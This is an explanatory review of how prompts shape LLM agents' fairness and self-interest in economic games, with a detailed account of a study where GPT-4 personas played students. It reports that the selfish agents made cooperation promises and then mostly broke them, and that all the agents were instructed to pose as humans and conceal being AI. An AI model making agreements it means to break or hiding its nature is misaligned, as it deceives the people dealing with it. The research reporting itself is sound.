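# Prompting language model agents to weigh fairness and self-interest in games

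## The games, the motives and the agents

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, gives it instructions and the current state of a task, and acts on the text it returns. Since about 2022, economists, psychologists and computer scientists have had such agents play the small games that experimental economists use to study selfishness, fairness and cooperation. These agents appeal to researchers partly because their motives seem adjustable. Telling a student volunteer to care more about strangers is unlikely to change much, but an experimenter can write "you care only about your own earnings" or "you also care about fairness" into a model's prompt (the text it receives) and watch how it plays when earnings and fairness conflict.

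The effect of such a sentence depends on the game that follows it, on what "fairness" means in that game, and on what else the program puts in the prompt.

### Five games

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A dictator with 10 dollars who cares only about money keeps all 10, but most people give some away. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game with 7,236 adults in representative samples from six rich countries. On average the dictators gave away 43%. About half of them gave exactly half, and only 9% gave nothing. Earlier laboratory experiments usually found less generosity, with average gifts of about 20% and a third of dictators giving nothing. The game is also unusually sensitive to procedure, and giving falls by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. Any single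 "human baseline" for dictators is therefore somewhat suspect.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a division of, for example, 100 dollars. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A selfish responder would take 1 dollar over nothing, so a selfish proposer who expects this offers 1 dollar. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found instead that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders turned down 16.2% of offers. Average offers varied a good deal between groups (one Peruvian sample offered 26% and one Japanese sample 51%, though both were tiny).

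In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to send back. Kovacs and colleagues gave both players 10 units and tripled whatever the sender passed on. If the sender passes 5, the receiver then holds 25. Returning 5 leaves the sender with 10 and the receiver with 20, while returning 10 leaves each with 15. A selfish receiver returns nothing, and a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed on half of their money and receivers returned 37% of what they had available. The six-country figures are similar, with 60% passed on and 34% returned.

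Even among people, sending mixes several motives and is only partly a bet on the other player's honesty. Kovacs and colleagues asked senders what they expected to get back, and found that strict self-interest could account for only about 44% of the choices. How much a person gave as a dictator predicted their sending better than their expectations did.

The public goods game extends the problem to a group. For example, four players might each start with 10 units and choose how many to contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies by 1.6 and shares equally. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it, so a selfish player contributes nothing. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 10, but if all four contribute everything, each ends with 16. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the holdout ends with 22 and the others with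 12. Groups of people typically contribute well above zero but well below the full amount. Many people also adjust their contributions to those of others. When Kovacs and colleagues asked participants how much they would contribute at each level of the group's average contribution, 82% contributed more as the average rose, 15% did not change their contribution, and 3% contributed less.

The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version, in which each player either cooperates or defects. For example, two cooperators might get 3 each and two defectors 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Across 37 older studies, people cooperated 47% of the time on average, but rates in individual studies ranged from 5% to 97%. *A Turing Test* (Mei,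 Xie and colleagues, 2023) reports that the students in its human comparison data cooperated 45.1% of the time in the opening round.

Some of that spread comes from the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, reviewed 96 studies and separated the danger of cooperating alone from the gain from defecting against a cooperator. The danger best explained differences between one-shot games, and the gain best explained differences between games with a fixed number of rounds.

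Repeating a game also changes how a selfish player should act. If both players know which round is the last, a selfish player defects in that round. Cooperating in the round before then can't secure any later cooperation, so the player defects there too, and so on back to the first round. If the players don't know when the game will end, defecting now can lead the other player to stop cooperating, so even a purely selfish player may have good reason to cooperate. Cooperation in a long game is therefore weak evidence of a kind motive, whether the player is a person or a language model.

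### Putting numbers on a motive

Economists use the term social preferences for the weight that a player's choices give to other people's payoffs. The best-known formula comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to capture inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal payoffs. For two players it reads:

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

Here x_i is the player's own payoff and x_j is the other player's. The parameter α is the penalty for each unit by which the player is behind, and β is the penalty for each unit by which the player is ahead. When α and β are both zero, the player is purely self-interested.

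In an ultimatum game over 100, an offer of s leaves the proposer with 100 − s, so a responder offered less than 50 is behind by 100 − 2s. If the responder has α = 0.5, accepting is worth s − 0.5(100 − 2s) = 2s − 50, while rejecting is worth 0 because both players get nothing. The responder therefore accepts offers above 25, rejects offers below 25, and is indifferent at 25. For example, an offer of 20 leaves the responder 60 behind, so accepting is worth 20 − 0.5(60) = −10. In general, the threshold is 100α/(1 + 2α), which approaches 50 as α grows.

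The same arithmetic shows that a decent-looking offer is weak evidence of a concern for fairness. A proposer who only mildly dislikes being ahead (β below 0.5) and knows the responder's α offers exactly 25, only to avoid rejection. In a dictator game that same proposer gives nothing, because each unit given away lowers the proposer's payoff by 1 and reduces discomfort by only 2β. With β above 0.5, the proposer gives exactly half in both games. Comparing the two games is therefore a useful test, because an agent instructed to care about fairness should keep sharing when the responder can't reject the offer.

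The formula does not easily account for dictators who give something between nothing and half. It also implies that offers of 49 and 50 should be accepted at almost the same rate, but in a large set of classroom games, acceptance jumped by about 16 percentage points at exactly half. People seem to treat an equal split as a category of its own, not just as the end of a smooth scale.

Psychologists more often use Social Value Orientation (SVO), which compresses the weight on another person's payoff into an angle. In the Slider Measure, designed by Ryan Murphy and colleagues, a person makes six choices among ways of dividing money with a stranger. The angle comes from the average amounts:

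SVO = arctan[(mean amount to the other − 50) / (mean amount to self − 50)]

Someone whose choices average 100 for themselves and 50 for the other person scores 0°, meaning they give the other person's payoff no weight. Averages of 85 and 85 give 45°, meaning equal weight. By convention, scores between about 22° and 57° count as prosocial, scores between about −12° and 22° as individualistic, and lower scores as competitive, since people in that range give up money to keep the other's payoff down. Researchers have begun to use these scores as instructions as well as measurements. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave language models SVO profiles taken from human participants.

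A person who wants the largest total and a person who wants equal shares can both score near 45° on the Slider Measure's six basic items, so the measure includes nine further questions to tell them apart.

### Three things that "fair" can mean

Prompts often blur this distinction. "Be fair" may mean equal division, concern for the total welfare of both players, or reciprocity, which means answering kindness with kindness and unkindness with refusal or punishment. For example, a player might have to choose among three allocations: 50 each; 60 for the player and 20 for the other; or 40 for the player and 110 for the other. A player who wants equal division would choose the first, a self-interested player the second, and a player who wants the highest total the third, which adds up to 150. Reciprocity doesn't favor any of the three, because the other player hasn't done anything yet.

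These motives lead to different choices only at certain moves in the games. For the prisoner's dilemma, the table below uses the payoffs given earlier and assumes that the player already knows the other player's move.

| Decision | Own payoff | Equal division | Total welfare | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator dividing 100 | Give 0 | Give 50 | Any split will do | No guidance |
| Responder offered 10 of 100 by a person | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
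| Responder offered 10 of 100 by a random draw | Accept | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Prisoner's dilemma, other cooperated | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Prisoner's dilemma, other defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Experiments have tested the random draw. People reject fewer low offers when a computer or a disinterested third party makes them than when the proposer does, even though the inequality is the same. So at least part of what looks like a dislike of inequality is a response to the proposer's behavior.

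A researcher who wants an agent to act on a particular motive should name it in the prompt. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) told some agents in simple dictator games to care only about equity, others to care about efficiency (the total payoff) and others to look after themselves. Each group chose accordingly.

Without an instruction, it can be hard to say which motive a model's play resembles. In 2023, Mei and colleagues found that GPT-4 always split the money equally as a dictator. As a responder, it most often said it would accept as little as 1 dollar out of 100. The equal split suggests a taste for equality, but accepting 1 dollar suggests the opposite. Across all the games, the formula that fitted GPT-4 best gave the two players' payoffs equal weight. People were slightly more selfish, with a weight of 0.6 on their own payoff.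 But a player who only adds up payoffs has no reason to prefer one division of a fixed sum to another, as Mei and colleagues point out, so the formula cannot explain GPT-4's equal split in the dictator game.

### The agent as a loop

Before an agent plays round four of a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the program running the game assembles a prompt. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the messages of the task. The system prompt often includes a persona prompt, which tells the agent who it is or what it cares about. The rules and payoffs follow, then a record of rounds one to three and a request for a move in a fixed format. The model returns text, perhaps a paragraph of reasoning followed by the letter A. The program extracts the letter, looks up the other player's move, computes the payoffs, adds the round to the record and builds the prompt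 for round five.

The model keeps nothing between calls. If the program leaves round one out of the record, that round can influence the next move only through a note that the agent wrote about it and the program kept.

Experiments differ in how much of this loop they use. Mei and colleagues ran each game role 30 times in separate sessions to see how much the answers varied. Saponara and colleagues used the centipede game, in which two players take turns either taking the larger share of a growing pot or passing. They asked each model about each of the six decision points separately, without playing the game through, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to "take" as the first word of its answer. This method is precise and takes little compute, but it leaves out anything that might build up between two players over time.

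A motive can enter through nearly every part of the loop:

- The task instruction can state it outright.
- The rules can hint at it, for instance by calling the other player a "partner" or an "opponent".
- Examples can show a player who shares, or one who never does.
- A request for chain-of-thought, meaning reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, can direct attention to the other player's position.
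- The memory can present a long run of betrayals, or only the last one, depending on the history length (how many past rounds the agent can see).
- A reflection module, a step in which the agent writes lessons from past play for use in later prompts, can turn one bad round into a standing policy of distrust.

An experimenter who changes the persona prompt therefore changes one of several influences on the agent, and the rest of the prompt may counteract that change.

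Models differ in how they play when they are given the rules but no motive, and this default behaviour can change from one release to the next. GPT-4 cooperated in 91.7% of opening rounds in the prisoner's dilemma that Mei and colleagues ran, about twice the human rate. In one version of the centipede game, Saponara and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 passed at every turn, while GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took the money from the third decision onwards. An instruction to be generous therefore has much more room to change GPT-5.4's play than GPT-5.1's.

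### What the agents are for

Some researchers want agents that can stand in for human subjects. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) proposed testing whether a model can reproduce the results of a whole sample of participants, with the ultimatum game as one of their cases. Horton and colleagues compare such agents to *Homo economicus*, the calculating figure of economic theory, because the researcher supplies the resources, information and preferences and then sees what follows. Such simulations are cheap enough to run before an experiment on people, although Horton and colleagues think the results still need checking against people.

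Other agents are meant to act for somebody, by setting a firm's prices or negotiating for a user. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) have this use in mind in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. They want the agent's choices to follow a stated preference, adjust when the payoffs change, and stay stable across prompts and settings, but not necessarily to resemble the average person's.

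Other agents are built to cooperate with people, who tend to cooperate less with machines than with each other. This tendency is called the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which 1,152 Chinese students played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new anonymous partner each round. Some students faced other students, and the rest faced fair, cooperative or selfish versions of an agent. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) covers longer relationships. Its subjects played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas against either GPT-5.2 or another person, without knowing which round of each game would be the last. Two of its conditions let players chat before every round and differed only in the partner, so comparing them isolates the effect of playing a machine.

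These aims call for different standards of success. Suppose an agent is told to care only about its own payoff and gives nothing in all 100 dictator games it plays. It follows the instruction perfectly but is a poor simulation of the adults in the six-country study, because only 9% of them gave nothing. If an agent with the same instruction gave away 20%, as people in laboratories often do, it would look more human, but a user who wanted a hard bargainer could reasonably object.

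Researchers measure human likeness in different ways. Mei and colleagues drew one move from the model and one from a human player, and asked which was more common among people. A model that always makes the most popular human move never loses this comparison, even though no real population behaves so uniformly. Aher and colleagues ask for a representative sample instead of one plausible person, which is harder. Saponara and colleagues likewise compare the model's probabilities with human frequencies at each decision, so a model that is too predictable scores worse. Following instructions can also help produce human likeness. Horton and colleagues give agents different preferences and combine them into samples that respond more like human subjects. Each agent has to obey its own instruction for the mixture to resemble people.

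An agent that deals with people could follow its user's wishes exactly and still leave the user worse off, because of how those people react to it. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports five games in which some players could delegate their decisions to an AI. In all five, people who faced an AI made choices that lowered payoffs, compared with people who faced a human.

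It is also hard to judge whether an agent has obeyed an ambiguous instruction. If the prompt asks for "fairness" and the agent accepts 10 dollars out of 100, it has complied under one reading, because the total payoff is 100 dollars instead of nothing, but failed under two others.

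## A complete fairness prompt and its test on people

A prompt that asks only for "fairness" leaves the agent to decide how much of its own payoff to give up for fairness. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, where the fair agent cares about the other player but puts itself first. They printed the whole prompt and tested it with Chinese students, so readers can compare how the prompt states the motive with how people reacted to the agent. A journal published the study in April 2026 as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, with the same data and slightly more cautious wording.

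Wang and colleagues wanted to eliminate the machine penalty, which seems to arise partly from weaker guilt. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues found in 2021, according to the review in *Playing Against the Machine*, that people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Earlier attempts to reduce the penalty mostly changed how the machine looked. Human-like faces and emotional expressions had little effect. Feminine features such as long hair worked in some studies, and so did hiding that the partner was a machine, but Wang and colleagues objected to both on ethical grounds. They wanted to know whether a machine could win cooperation through its conduct while people knew it was a machine.

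### The prompt, part by part

The agents ran on GPT-4. The system prompt tells the model to think about strategy in English and write its messages in Chinese, and it includes sample dialogues of Chinese people. The supplement omits these dialogues, but they appear between two instructions about language, so they are probably meant to show tone rather than how to play. The prompt then says that the model will play with a different human each round, inserts the persona and gives the rules.

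The game is a prisoner's dilemma, although the rules don't include that name. Each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, each gets 70 points, and if both choose B, each gets 40. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 80 and the other gets 10. So A is cooperation and B is defection. Wang and colleagues used neutral letters and reworded the rules because GPT-4's training data surely included many textbook versions of this game, and the model might otherwise have repeated an answer from them. In the prompt, the other player is called an "associate" rather than a "partner" or "opponent".

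Messages must be colloquial and no longer than 20 words, and the agent must not reveal that it is an AI assistant. The prompt also warns the agent not to treat its associate's messages as instructions. This warning matters because developers train language models to do what users ask, and a participant who writes "choose A" is effectively making a request.

The program inserts one of three persona texts. The three kinds of agent differ only in this text and in the persona's name, which comes up again later.

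| Persona | Motivation | The other player's payoff and feelings | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Maximize both players' payoffs | Cares about them | Assists, doesn't compete |
| Fair | Maximize its own payoff, but also care about fairness | Values them, but less than its own | None given |
| Selfish | Maximize its own payoff only | Doesn't care about them | Neither assists nor competes |

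The fair persona starts with the same goal as the selfish one, "to maximize your own payoff". It then adds a concern for fairness, without saying whether that means equal payoffs, a high total or reciprocity, and ends with a reminder that the agent's own feelings and benefits come first. The personas also differ in several ways at once. For example, only the cooperative one tells the agent to assist people, and only the fair one mentions fairness. The experiment can therefore compare whole personas but can't show which phrase caused a difference in behavior.

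Before its first message, the agent has to write out four steps. It works out what each player gets if it chooses B, does the same for A, picks an "ideal strategy pair" that suits its persona, and writes a message to persuade the other player to do their part. The selfish persona's ideal pair is B for itself and A for the other player, and the obvious way to get someone to choose A is to promise A in return. Wang and colleagues correctly stress that they never told any agent to make or break an agreement, but the fourth step gives a selfish agent a strong reason to make agreements that it then breaks. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), reports that selfish agents declared an intention to cooperate 99.4% of the time, compared with 83.3% for people.

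After the messages, the decision prompt shows the agent the conversation, the results of past rounds and its total score. It then asks for five steps:

1. Work out how choosing B affects both players' payoffs.
2. Do the same for A.
3. Review the past rounds, remembering that this associate is new.
4. Review this round's messages and think about whether to trust the associate.
5. Remember the persona and choose.

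Because the associate is always new, the agent can use the history in step 3 only to judge how people in general behave. An agent that four different people have just cheated has some reason to expect a fifth to cheat too. The persona appears in the system prompt, when the agent plans its message, and again just before it chooses. Stating it only once, well before the decision, might have less effect.

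### Why a fair player might break a promise

The Fehr-Schmidt formula shows why a fair player might agree to cooperate and then defect. It subtracts a penalty from the player's payoff for being behind, weighted by α, and another for being ahead, weighted by β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and the player thinks the other will choose A with probability p. When their choices differ in this game, the players end up 70 points apart, so the penalty is 35.

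Value of choosing A = 70p + (10 − 35)(1 − p) = 95p − 25

Value of choosing B = (80 − 35)p + 40(1 − p) = 5p + 40

Choosing A is better only if 90p is more than 65, so the player needs to be at least 72% sure that the other will cooperate. A player who is 60% sure will defect, even after a friendly exchange in which both promised A. This player doesn't want to exploit anyone and would gladly cooperate if it were certain that the other would too. It breaks the promise because its worst outcome is to get 10 points while the other gets 80.

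In general, the player cooperates only if p exceeds (30 + 70α)/(20 + 70α + 70β). With β held at 0.5, the threshold is 55% for a player who doesn't mind being behind (α = 0) and 80% for one who minds a great deal (α = 1). If β is below about 0.14, the player defects even when certain that the other will cooperate, because the 10 extra points from defecting outweigh the discomfort of being ahead.

The other two personas don't need to guess what the other player will do. A selfish player chooses B because it earns more whatever the other player does. A player who maximizes the total always chooses A, because A raises the total from 90 to 140 if the other player cooperates and from 80 to 90 if the other defects.

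However, the fair persona's instruction to "value the other's payoff, but less than your own" doesn't have to mean inequity aversion. It could also describe a player who counts each point for the other player as half a point of its own. Such a player should cooperate whenever p is above one third. The same persona text is therefore consistent with thresholds of both 72% and 33%, and it doesn't specify which of them, if either, GPT-4 should use.

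### What happened when people played

The experiment ran from March to May 2024 in computer laboratories at five universities in Xi'an, Kunming and Taiyuan. The 1,152 participants, with an average age of 20, formed eight groups of 144. Partners changed in each of the ten rounds, so nobody could gain by building a good reputation with a partner. Before choosing, each player sent two messages to their partner. Points were exchanged for money, and participants earned 63 yuan on average.

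People in four groups knew from the instructions whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". People in the other four knew only that a partner might be either. The table gives the results for the first four groups, which had full disclosure. The second column compares how often people cooperated with each kind of agent to how often they cooperated with each other, with a confidence interval in brackets. The effect size d expresses the difference between these rates in standard deviations.

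| Partner | Gap to human pairs (percentage points) | d | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements broken by the participant | Agreements broken by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | −3.8 (−13.1 to 5.4) | −0.11 | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | −16.9 (−26.1 to −7.6) | −0.52 | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Selfish agent | −26.5 (−35.8 to −17.3) | −0.97 | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

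People cooperated about as much with fair agents as with each other, and clearly less with the other two kinds of agent. However, the interval for fair agents still allows for cooperation up to 13 points lower than between people. People cooperated 13.1 points more with fair agents than with cooperative ones (3.8 to 22.3), even though the cooperative agents never let anyone down.

A machine penalty did survive in how people kept their word. They broke 57% of their agreements with fair agents and 45% of those with other people. Fair agents made up most of the lost ground by reaching more agreements in the first place. (The gain may be smaller than it looks. The supplement gives 75.5% for human pairs, but the significance tests printed beside that figure make sense only if the true one is near 80%.)

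The fair agents lost many points by keeping their agreements. People kept only 43% of their agreements with them, so an agent that kept its own side earned about 36 points on average, less than the 40 it would have had from mutual defection. Breaking the agreement would have earned it about 57. An inequity-averse player with α = β = 0.5 and accurate beliefs would have broken nearly every agreement, because 43% is far below the 72% at which such a player would keep its side. GPT-4 broke fewer than one in ten. Either it greatly overestimated how often people would keep their agreements, or it played like the more generous kind of fair agent, for which 43% is enough. This is a problem for anyone who wants an agent to represent them, because students exploited the agent more often than not even though its prompt told it to put its own benefit first.

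When the instructions didn't specify what the partner was, the pattern was weaker. People again treated fair agents much like human partners (a gap of 2.2 points) and cooperated less with selfish ones (a gap of 12.5 points). But the cooperative agents were only 6.3 points behind human pairs, and the fair agents' lead over them shrank to 4.1 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 13.8. Wang and colleagues describe the key results as unchanged, which seems too strong. The most interesting of those results is the advantage of fairness over plain cooperativeness, and the data don't establish it in this setting.

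Participants who weren't told whether their partners were human or agents still tended to tell them apart. When asked afterwards whether their partners had been human, on a scale from −3 to 3, they averaged 1.39 for human partners and about −1.2 for agents. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants could tell because the agents sometimes wrote things that didn't fit the context. If people recognized the agents without being told, it isn't obvious why an official label made such a difference to the cooperative persona.

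Differences between the groups of students could explain some of the results, because the persona changed together with the city, the university and the month. The fair agents played only students in Xi'an, while the cooperative and selfish agents played students in Kunming (with disclosure) or Taiyuan (without). The human pairs played in Kunming with disclosure and in Xi'an without it, which allows two comparisons within a city. In Kunming, people cooperated much less with openly labeled cooperative agents than with other people. In Xi'an, people cooperated about equally with unlabeled fair agents and with other people. Both results fit the published explanation. But every comparison of fair with cooperative agents is between cities, as is the comparison of openly labeled fair agents with human pairs.

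### What people believed about the agents

After the last round, participants guessed how often the other participants in their group had cooperated, and a correct guess earned a bonus. With disclosure, the average guess was 54% among those who had faced fair agents, 39% among those who had faced cooperative agents, 37% for human partners and 22% for selfish agents. Guesses in the cooperative-agent groups were polarized, because some participants expected people to reciprocate the agents' cooperation while others expected people to take advantage of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents established cooperation as a social norm.

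The journal version makes clear that "norm" here means a belief about what others do, which is weaker than a belief about what they ought to do. People who faced agents had never seen another participant's choice, so they had to guess from their own behavior and the agents'. Those who had faced fair agents seem to have overestimated how much others cooperated, since people cooperated no more with fair agents than with each other. Participants' guesses were the best predictor of their own cooperation, but someone who has just cooperated eight times may assume that others did too.

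Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, more likeable and even fairer than the fair agents, but less intelligent. On a scale from −3 to 3, the cooperative agents averaged −0.1 for intelligence, while the fair agents averaged 0.5 and human partners 0.6. Across the three personas, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation much better than perceived trustworthiness did, and people apparently took advantage of the cooperative agents even though they liked them and believed their promises.

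### Whether broken promises help

Wang and colleagues argue that the fair agents succeeded partly because they were imperfect. They appeal to strong reciprocity, Ernst Fehr and his coauthors' term for being willing to cooperate but ready to stop, or to punish, when others don't cooperate. Much human cooperation works this way. On this account, an agent that always cooperates seems alien and easy to exploit, but people apply the norms they use with each other to an agent that sometimes withdraws, because it behaves like a person.

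The agents' written reasoning gives this some support, though a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice. Experts read the reasoning behind each broken promise and rated how well four motives explained it, again from −3 to 3. For fair agents, risk aversion averaged about 1.6 and inequality aversion about 1.0, while deliberate exploitation of a trusting partner averaged −2.6. The calculation above would predict this for a fair player with doubts about its partner. Selfish agents' reasoning mostly showed unconditional defection.

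The evidence that the broken promises themselves encouraged cooperation is much weaker. It comes from a curve, fitted to all the human-agent rounds, that relates how often an agent broke promises to how often people cooperated with it. According to the published equation, predicted human cooperation is about 32% when agents never break promises, rises by only about five points to 37% when they break 18% of them, and falls below 20% when they break most of them. All the cooperative agents are at the left end of the curve, and many of the fair ones are a little further along. The rise could therefore reflect anything that differed between the two groups, including their messages, their cities and the ratings of their intelligence.

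The breaches also seem too rare to have had such a large effect. With agreements in 87.5% of rounds and breaches in 9.6% of those, a participant who faced fair agents saw fewer than one broken agreement per game on average. If breaches fell at random, about four in ten participants saw none. Nor was the fair agents' breach rate particularly human. People broke 45% of their agreements with each other, so the fair agent was much closer to the cooperative agent, which broke none, than to a student.

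Strong reciprocity also suits this game poorly. Both players chose at the same time and never met again, so an agent could not punish the person who had cheated it. If it defected because of an earlier betrayal, it hurt a new player, who may well have kept their promise. That player would see the agent agree to choose A and then choose B, and could not tell whether the motive was fairness or greed.

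A cleaner test would leave the cooperative agent's messages alone and have the program reverse one in ten of the agent's choices at random. If people then cooperated more, imperfection would be the explanation. Otherwise, the explanation would have to be something else about the fair persona, such as how it negotiated.

A later experiment suggests that being reliable is not a disadvantage when a partner can retaliate. *Playing Against the Machine* studied 234 players in repeated games. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat, 84% when they chatted once before each game, and 85% when they chatted before every round. With chat in every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, although this difference was only borderline significant and faded in the later games. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games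 out of ten and rarely defected first, and when cooperation broke down, the human was almost always responsible.

This partner was about as dependable as the cooperative GPT-4 agent, yet people did not exploit it, probably because GPT-5.2 answered defection with defection and kept defecting for longer than people usually do. Each player earned 30 points a round for mutual cooperation and 17 for mutual defection, while defecting against a cooperator earned 37. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Someone who cooperated throughout could expect about 150 points in a game, while someone who defected from the start and met lasting retaliation could expect about 105. Even a selfish person should cooperate on those terms, so the result can't show that people felt fairly treated. It does suggest that the valuable half of strong reciprocity is the credible threat to stop cooperating,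 and that an agent can make this threat without ever breaking a promise to someone who keeps theirs.

Among people who chatted with the AI before every round, the most common strategy was to cooperate whatever happened. It best described 40% of them, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. With human partners, the most common strategy was tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. People kept nearly all their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

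### How far the result carries

In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the persona texts also worked on other models, though not to the same degree. They gave the prompts to GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and had groups of ten agents play each other. On every model, cooperative agents cooperated, selfish agents mostly defected, and fair agents cooperated less with selfish agents than with the others. But fair agents broke 3.8% of their agreements on GPT-4, about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini, and 18.7% on Claude, nearly five times the GPT-4 rate. Selfish agents broke 65% on GPT-4 and at least 94% on the rest. No people took part, so the simulations can't show whether the fair agents on Claude would have won as much human cooperation as those on GPT-4.

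All four models are now old. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, and a current model may not respond to "prioritize your own feelings" in the same way. The participants were students at Chinese universities playing for modest sums, and people elsewhere may have different attitudes toward machines.

The instruction to pose as a person is a more awkward limitation. Each persona text begins by telling the agent that it is a human, and the system prompt forbids it to reveal otherwise. With disclosure, participants read on their screens that their partner was a machine, then chatted with a machine posing as a person. Without disclosure, the agents helped conceal what they were, and the rules barred participants from asking about a partner's identity. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier researchers for hiding machines, and they did tell every participant that machines might be involved. But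 an agent built for real negotiations might have to admit that it is an AI when asked, and the experiment doesn't show how well the fair persona would work if it did.

### The machine penalty in other settings

Most of this evidence concerns pairs. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) studies mixed groups of people and AIs and finds that cooperation depends on how the members behave, not on whether one is labeled an AI. This is more consistent with the GPT-5.2 results than with the idea that people have a fixed reluctance to deal with machines.

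Other group experiments do find that people are reluctant to cooperate with machines. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game with partners they assumed were human or machine. Letting players either reward or punish each other raised cooperation with supposed machines, but neither option alone closed the gap with supposed humans. Offering both did close it, because the combination worked especially well with supposed machines and poorly with supposed humans.

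People may also resent it when an AI makes another person's decisions. In the five-game delegation experiment by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), the damage appeared only when participants knew that ChatGPT had taken over the other player's decision. Those who were unsure whether they faced a person or an AI behaved as usual.

However, the mere suspicion that others were using AI did harm in an experiment by Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*. They recruited 241 people from the University of Bonn's subject pool for a one-shot public goods game in groups of four, with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per contributed token to every member. The key comparison was between two sets of people who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew that the same ban applied to everyone in their group. The other set learned that some members might be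 using AI to help them decide, though people made every decision in both cases.

People contributed 9.53 tokens on average when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might, a drop of about 22%. (The paper reports 29% because it divides by the smaller number.) The evidence for this drop is modest (one-sided p = 0.042), but effort also fell, from 12.6 to 10.4 out of 20, in a second game where each person chose an effort level and the group's success depended on its least diligent member. This surprised Atella-Suri and Kube, who had predicted that AI advice would make others seem more rational and therefore easier to coordinate with.

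The share of free riders, who never contributed whatever the others gave, was similar whether or not AI might be involved, at 12% in one condition and 13% in the other. Most people in both conditions contributed more when others did, but those who matched others' contributions did so less strongly when AI might be involved. They also felt less close to group members who might be using it, and they thought the group would consider a smaller contribution appropriate.

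Whether these people were right to be wary depends on which AI the others used. Atella-Suri and Kube asked two chatbots about the public goods problem 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised contributing nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast advised contributing nothing 43 times and everything 54 times.

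## Telling the agent what to care about

The fair persona that Wang and colleagues tested combined a goal, a concern for fairness and a reminder about feelings in one paragraph. Most experimenters change much less. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes perhaps the smallest possible change, where the dictator's system prompt is either "You are a generous decision maker" or "You are a selfish decision maker". Researchers have tried at least six kinds of sentence, which differ mainly in how much they leave the model to work out.

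| Kind of sentence | Example | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Care only about your own payoff | Which move serves the objective |
| Character | You are a selfless philanthropist | What such a person wants, then which move serves it |
| Personality score | Selfishness level 4 of 5, with a description | How such a person acts in this role |
| Demographic identity | A married woman of 45 with a degree | Whether any of this matters to the choice |
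| Manner of play | Be aggressive | What the aggression is for |
| General role | You are a helpful assistant | Everything about the motive |

An objective can also combine several priorities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, uses 24 personas that differ in how they prioritize the agent's own payoff, other people's payoffs, equality and the environment.

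### Objectives, taken literally

The simplest test of a stated objective uses allocation games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin designed for people in 2002. One player, the dictator, chooses between two fixed allocations, so experimenters can pick pairs that separate one motive from another. In one game the dictator can take 600 and leave the other player 300, or take 500 and leave 700. A selfish dictator takes the 600, while one who wants a smaller gap or a larger total takes the 500. Another game separates those last two motives by offering a choice between 400 each and an unequal allocation with a higher total. When people played it, 52% chose the equal split.

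Horton and colleagues gave agents one of three sentences: "You only care about fairness between players", "You only care about the total payoff of both players" or "You only care about your own payoff". GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek each played six of the games 100 times with each sentence and 100 times with none. Without a sentence, Llama-3-70B tended to choose selfishly, and the other three models tended to choose the higher total payoff. With a sentence, almost all of the agents chose accordingly.

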